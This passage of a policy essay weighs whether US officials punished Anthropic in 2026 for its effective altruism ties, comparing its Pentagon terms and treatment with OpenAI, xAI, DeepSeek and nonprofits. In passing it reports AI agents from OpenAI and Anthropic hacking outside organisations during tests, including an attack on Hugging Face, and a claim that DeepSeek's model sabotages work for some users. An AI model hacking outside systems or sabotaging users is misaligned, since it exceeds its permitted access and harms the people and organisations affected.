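### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Anthropic had held out only over surveillance and weapons, so OpenAI appeared to be asking for more. But a principle in an announcement doesn't bind the customer. OpenAI also published its main contract clauses, and these are narrower:

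| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy limits what the military may do | "All lawful purposes", with some conditions |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of such weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought personal data |
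| Automated decisions | Not part of the dispute | No high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a human |
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or its contractors | OpenAI, through the cloud |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, monitoring software and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

OpenAI gave way on weapons. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it has no effect if no rule requires human control. The defence department's main policy, a January 2023 directive, calls for testing and human judgement but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a defence secretary can revise it.

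OpenAI relies more on a technical limit, which is that it supplies its models only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. The limit makes such a use harder but doesn't rule it out, because a drone with a data link can take instructions from a distant computer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that OpenAI was also working on voice control for drone swarms in a military trial. A person gives the orders in such a system, but OpenAI's technology still helps control the weapons.

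OpenAI got better terms on surveillance. The clause it first published barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that expressly covers personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's models. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had reportedly collapsed a few days earlier because it wanted to analyse bought data in bulk. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had just refused Anthropic.

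The new clause covers only "deliberate" tracking, but Anthropic had warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The Center for AI Safety mentions sceptics who think the wording is vague enough to still permit surveillance. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof that the limits would hold.

OpenAI also says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so that later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this, because they give a date for the weapons directive but not for "applicable law" or "Department policy". A government lawyer could argue that those terms mean whatever is in force at the time.

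The two companies differed most over enforcement. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and will run and update classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't intervene.

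### Why the Pentagon treated them differently

The conduct explanation easily accounts for OpenAI's contract. Hegseth had demanded the words "all lawful uses", which Anthropic refused, and OpenAI accepted nearly the same words. OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon shared its principles, while Amodei had publicly explained why he couldn't accept the Pentagon's terms.

This explanation accounts less well for the punishment of Anthropic. In the memo he completed on 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. The same day, OpenAI described an arrangement in which it would run the safety software itself and could update that software while the military was using the model. A commander who feared interference from a supplier should have worried more about OpenAI. Michael could answer that he trusted a company that had accepted his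 terms, but that would mean he objected more to Anthropic's attitude than to any technical danger.

OpenAI claims that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. If that is right, the Pentagon accepted stricter limits from one company hours after denouncing another for insisting on looser ones, which would seriously weaken the conduct explanation. Sceptics think OpenAI kept the language of the limits but gave up their substance, in which case the conduct explanation still holds. The published clauses fall somewhere between these accounts. OpenAI made a real concession on weapons, got similar protection on surveillance, and kept more technical control. A difference of that size could decide which company gets a contract, but it hardly explains a boycott of the other.

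The belief explanation fits the outcome too, since officials punished the company with the stronger EA ties. The pretext explanation also fits, because OpenAI had better political connections. Federal election filings show that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump.

OpenAI disagreed with the government about Anthropic, telling officials that the company should not be designated a supply chain risk and asking the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. OpenAI suffered no known penalty for this, though it was also signing a contract at the time. Michael's hopeful email of 4 March suggests that Anthropic could also have reached a deal without cutting any of its EA ties.

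### The government's work with Mythos

Comparing Anthropic with itself over time avoids some of these difficulties, because its EA ties stayed much the same while the government's treatment of it changed. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 and excluded the company the following March, but officials were dealing with it again by April.

They came back because Claude Mythos Preview was good at finding software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers used them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. It also put substantial resources into securing critical software,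 at no cost to national security customers. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules for agencies that wanted to use Mythos.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an *Axios* report that the NSA was already using the model, which Anthropic had then made available to only about 40 organisations. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose Section 4713 designation of Anthropic was still in force. The six-month phase-out may have allowed this, but it would be odd for a department that feared sabotage by Anthropic to adopt the company's newest model.

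Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent changed course just as quickly. On 2 March he announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Some weeks later he was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously, which helped to reopen contact with the company. Amodei held senior-level discussions on 17 April, the day Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) appeared. Anthropic called the discussions "productive and constructive".

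Effective altruism alone can't explain these changes, because the ties to it were there throughout. They could still have made officials quicker to take offence. The government may also have dealt with Anthropic reluctantly, because no other company had a comparable model. The Mythos episode shows that EA ties didn't prevent government work when officials wanted the product badly enough. Judge Rita Lin used the same episode as evidence that officials didn't really think Anthropic was a saboteur.

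### Britain and Florida

Britain has gone further and put people with EA ties inside the government. Its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, began in 2023 as a taskforce under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, joined the taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that grew out of Nick Bostrom's Oxford institute and received Open Philanthropy grants. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute, and Leung later became the prime minister's adviser on AI as well.

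These appointments are weak evidence about Washington, because British ministers wanted expertise in AI risk and did not object to the people who offered it. They do show that the movement's ideas don't provoke every government. Anthropic still faces pressure in Britain. On 4 December 2026 Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had already declined once, arguing that the hidden passages could help other developers move faster. Byrne offered to keep the document confidential and complained that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. He was pressing Anthropic to take the danger more seriously, which is nearly the opposite of the White House's complaint.

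American Republicans have also worked with the movement's allies. The Center for AI Safety reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida told state agencies to cooperate with the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn's group, on protecting children from AI. It also reports that the White House had pressed Republican legislators in Utah to drop an AI safety bill about cyber risks and children. The bill itself is enough to explain that pressure, without any reference to effective altruism.

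### Developers under pressure for other reasons

Elon Musk's company xAI has weak EA ties, although Musk has warned of AI catastrophe for years. In January 2026 the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The images are enough to explain the investigations, whatever xAI's philosophy.

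The government treated xAI more leniently. Officials who worried about hidden bias and unpredictable behaviour in Claude evidently tolerated a good deal of both in Grok. Grok posted messages praising Hitler in July 2025, about a week before the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI. In January 2026, during the scandal over the images, Hegseth said the military would put Grok on its networks. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite reports that Trump had spent hours talking to Grok in the Oval Office the month before, asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and came away thinking it "ingenious".

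That looks like favouritism, which supports the pretext explanation, but Musk wasn't always in favour. In June 2025, after Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, Trump suggested ending government contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. He didn't carry out the threat, and xAI's Pentagon agreement came a month later. Still, a quarrel with the president was enough to put a company's government business at risk, regardless of its owner's views on effective altruism.

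OpenAI has also faced pressure from Republicans in Congress. In May 2026 Comer (2026), the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman asking for a briefing and documents on conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. Senator Josh Hawley later opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. CyberScoop reports that he called the leadership's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence in support of his inquiry. At the time, the White House was dismissing the fear of AI catastrophe as a hoax.

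Other officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike when the companies had done similar things. Both disclosed in the summer that models under test had hacked outside organisations. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two letters, signed by 51 House Democrats, that asked the companies for explanations and called for hearings. A letter of 10 August from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to summon the heads of the largest AI companies. Democrats had little reason to share the Trump administration's dislike of Anthropic, but they still demanded answers from it as well as from OpenAI.

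On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans formal investigations of both companies over the same incidents. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the law's research exemption protects such tests. That legal question is the same for companies with strong and weak EA ties.

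The NSA's reported request in early December is more informative because it came from within the Trump administration. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency asked both companies to stop work on codebreaking and limit any later research to a small team coordinating with it. Both had found weaknesses in encryption. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The administration reportedly made the same request of its favoured supplier and the company it had tried to exclude.

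The government had been less even-handed in June, when it issued Anthropic a binding export order but made only an informal request to OpenAI. Officials may have thought Anthropic's models were more dangerous, or they may have trusted OpenAI more.

Export controls on AI can have little to do with effective altruism. China's large developers have no notable EA ties, yet their government wants control over where their models go. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that would restrict Chinese companies from deploying certain models abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

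Several federal agencies have each banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, but no official has designated DeepSeek a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which isn't neutral about AI regulation, says DeepSeek's AI sabotages work for users who oppose the Chinese Communist Party. If that is correct, DeepSeek fits the description of a hostile supplier much better than Anthropic does. The Pentagon had less need to designate DeepSeek, though, because it wasn't supplying the military's classified systems.

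In September Trump's allies singled out Amodei, although the heads of rival companies had joined his call for a slowdown. One source close to the administration described him to Curi and Caputo as "the embodiment of an ideology". This is some of the better evidence for the belief explanation. But Amodei had already sued the administration, and the reporters attribute his prominence partly to that year's "major fallouts" with it.

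### Official action against people and non-profits

If officials were targeting effective altruists, we would expect them to pursue individuals and charities as well as a large company with good lawyers. Little of this has happened in public, and federal officials are not known to have cited a target's EA ties as the reason for any subpoena, prosecution or tax review.

The nearest thing to such pressure is an inquiry that Senator Ted Cruz opened in 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding* describes his letters to four agencies about outside organisations that paid the salaries of federal AI staff. Cruz named Dustin Moskovitz as "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement" who was funding fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. But he also named Eric Schmidt as such a funder, and accused technology companies of an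 "anti-competitive agenda". His complaint would have been much the same without Moskovitz's ties to effective altruism. Cruz was then the committee's senior minority member, so he could request documents but could not, on his own, compel anyone to supply them.

That November, in a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. He pointed out that the group was based in Britain, worked with the British AI Safety Institute, was holding a conference with it in San Francisco, and had lobbied in Washington. He also accused it of focusing on "left-wing social policy". The request wasn't frivolous, because the law on foreign agents can apply to people who lobby for a foreign charity, but working with a government body is different from taking its orders. GovAI has much stronger EA ties than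 most think tanks, so Cruz could easily have attacked the movement by name, but he focused on foreign influence and censorship and didn't mention effective altruism.

In an earlier letter, from December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee questioned a planned partnership between the standards agency NIST and the RAND Corporation. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* links RAND to effective altruism, but the complaints it reports are ones a committee can reasonably raise about any grant: secrecy, the lack of an open competition and the quality of the research, in this case on AI safety.

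Groups without notable EA ties have had similar or worse treatment. Cruz later investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. He objected to federal grants awarded under Biden's "equity" policies and to the group's work with state legislators on AI bills. In a July 2026 letter, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that oppose American AI infrastructure (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They wrote about China and a network of socialist organisations funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, but did not mention effective altruist donors.

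Congress writes to non-profits about many subjects. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations Tracker*, for example, has a May 2026 entry on letters to universities that had received foreign gifts. A letter is also milder pressure than a tax investigation, which can end the tax deductions for a charity's donors and eventually force the charity to close.

The absence of EA targets is most striking in tax enforcement. In September 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, both Democrats, demanded an explanation of reports that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups. Their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) names the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. It also mentions Trump's suggestion in 2025 that Harvard should lose its exemption. It doesn't mention Coefficient Giving, Good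 Ventures or any other large EA funder. The account of the plan comes from a *New York Post* report, and the Treasury could have had other names on its list. As far as is known, though, officials who wanted to use the tax system against ideological opponents started with better-known groups.

The evidence from appointments is slightly different. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to head the government's main centre for testing AI models, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term. The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to "move in a different direction", but Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

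If so, Burns is the clearest case of an individual losing a government post over an association of this kind. But the association was with a company that was suing the government, and nobody is reported to have asked about his views on charity or the far future. He was removed in the same month that officials were seeking access to Anthropic's model Mythos. They apparently wanted the model more than the company's former staff, which fits distrust of a political opponent at least as well as hostility to a philosophy.

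Two years earlier, in March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. As civil servants, they had no power to stop the appointment, and the Biden administration made it the following month.

OpenAI has also subpoenaed critics of AI companies, and people sometimes mistake this for government action. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, it sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring plans, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home during dinner. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. A subpoena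 in a private lawsuit has a court's authority behind it and can be frightening and expensive to answer, but OpenAI chose the targets, so the subpoenas are not evidence of whether officials object to effective altruism.

### The cases side by side

Sorting the cases by EA ties and treatment gives a table with no empty cells:

| | Pressed | Accepted, hired or consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong EA ties | Anthropic in February and June 2026; GovAI in Cruz's letter; Anthropic over its agents' hacking and its cryptography research | Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement; Anthropic's work with agencies on Mythos; Leung and Christiano in Britain; Christiano in the US in 2024 |
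| Weak EA ties | OpenAI over conflicts of interest, hacking and cryptography; xAI over Grok; DeepSeek; Chinese developers under the draft export rules; the Future of Privacy Forum | OpenAI, xAI and Google at the Pentagon |

Burns is hard to place in the table because the reported objection to him was a tie to Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's work in Florida belongs in the top right cell if Tallinn's role counts as a strong tie.

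EA ties are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for government pressure. This rules out only the crudest version of the belief explanation, in which officials always punish effective altruists. EA ties could still make pressure more likely or more severe, just as smoking causes lung cancer although many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

Anthropic has faced more severe pressure than OpenAI or xAI. Those two have had letters, investigations and threats, but neither has faced, as Anthropic has, a ban across all federal agencies or an order to military contractors to stop trading with it. The Center for AI Safety found in March that no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced equivalent sanctions. The table doesn't show this difference because it counts a senator's letter and a government-wide ban equally. Anyone who favors the conduct explanation has to show why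 Anthropic's refusal deserved much harsher treatment than other companies' offences, which is hard to do from the contract alone.

### How little a few cases can prove

Five American companies are prominent in building general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If officials had picked one to punish at random, they would have had a 20% chance of picking Anthropic, the company with the strongest EA ties, so the match is weak evidence that those ties caused the punishment. Anthropic was also the only one of the five to back SB 53 publicly and the one that refused Hegseth's clause, and each of those facts matches the punishment as well as its EA ties do.

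The ban, the boycott and the two designations in 2026 came from a single quarrel among the same few people, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Cases from London, Brussels and Beijing are independent of that quarrel, but for the same reason they are almost no evidence of what Trump or Hegseth was thinking.

The cases are also here because they made news, and journalists rarely report an appointment that goes smoothly. Suppose officials reject three of 100 government job applicants with EA ties over some political association, and reject three of 100 comparable applicants without such ties for the same reason. EA ties would have made no difference, but a newspaper that looked only for rejected effective altruists would find three alarming stories. News coverage can also understate the effect of EA ties, because an official who quietly leaves effective altruists off a shortlist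 creates no public record, and the applicants may never learn why they were left off.

Even the labels are debatable. Calling OpenAI's ties weak makes sense for 2026 but not for 2017. Musk fears AI catastrophe but does not belong to the movement, so his case tests whether officials punish that fear but offers little evidence about whether they dislike effective altruists as a group.

The best test would be a developer with weak EA ties that refused the Pentagon's terms as publicly as Anthropic did. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018, also under Trump, comes closest. Military leaders criticised the company, but the government didn't call it a security risk or tell contractors to avoid it. This supports the belief explanation, or at least counts against the idea that any refusal would have brought the same penalty. But Google left when its contract ended instead of asking to stay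 on its own conditions, the military depended far less on AI at the time, and a different defence secretary, Jim Mattis, was in office.
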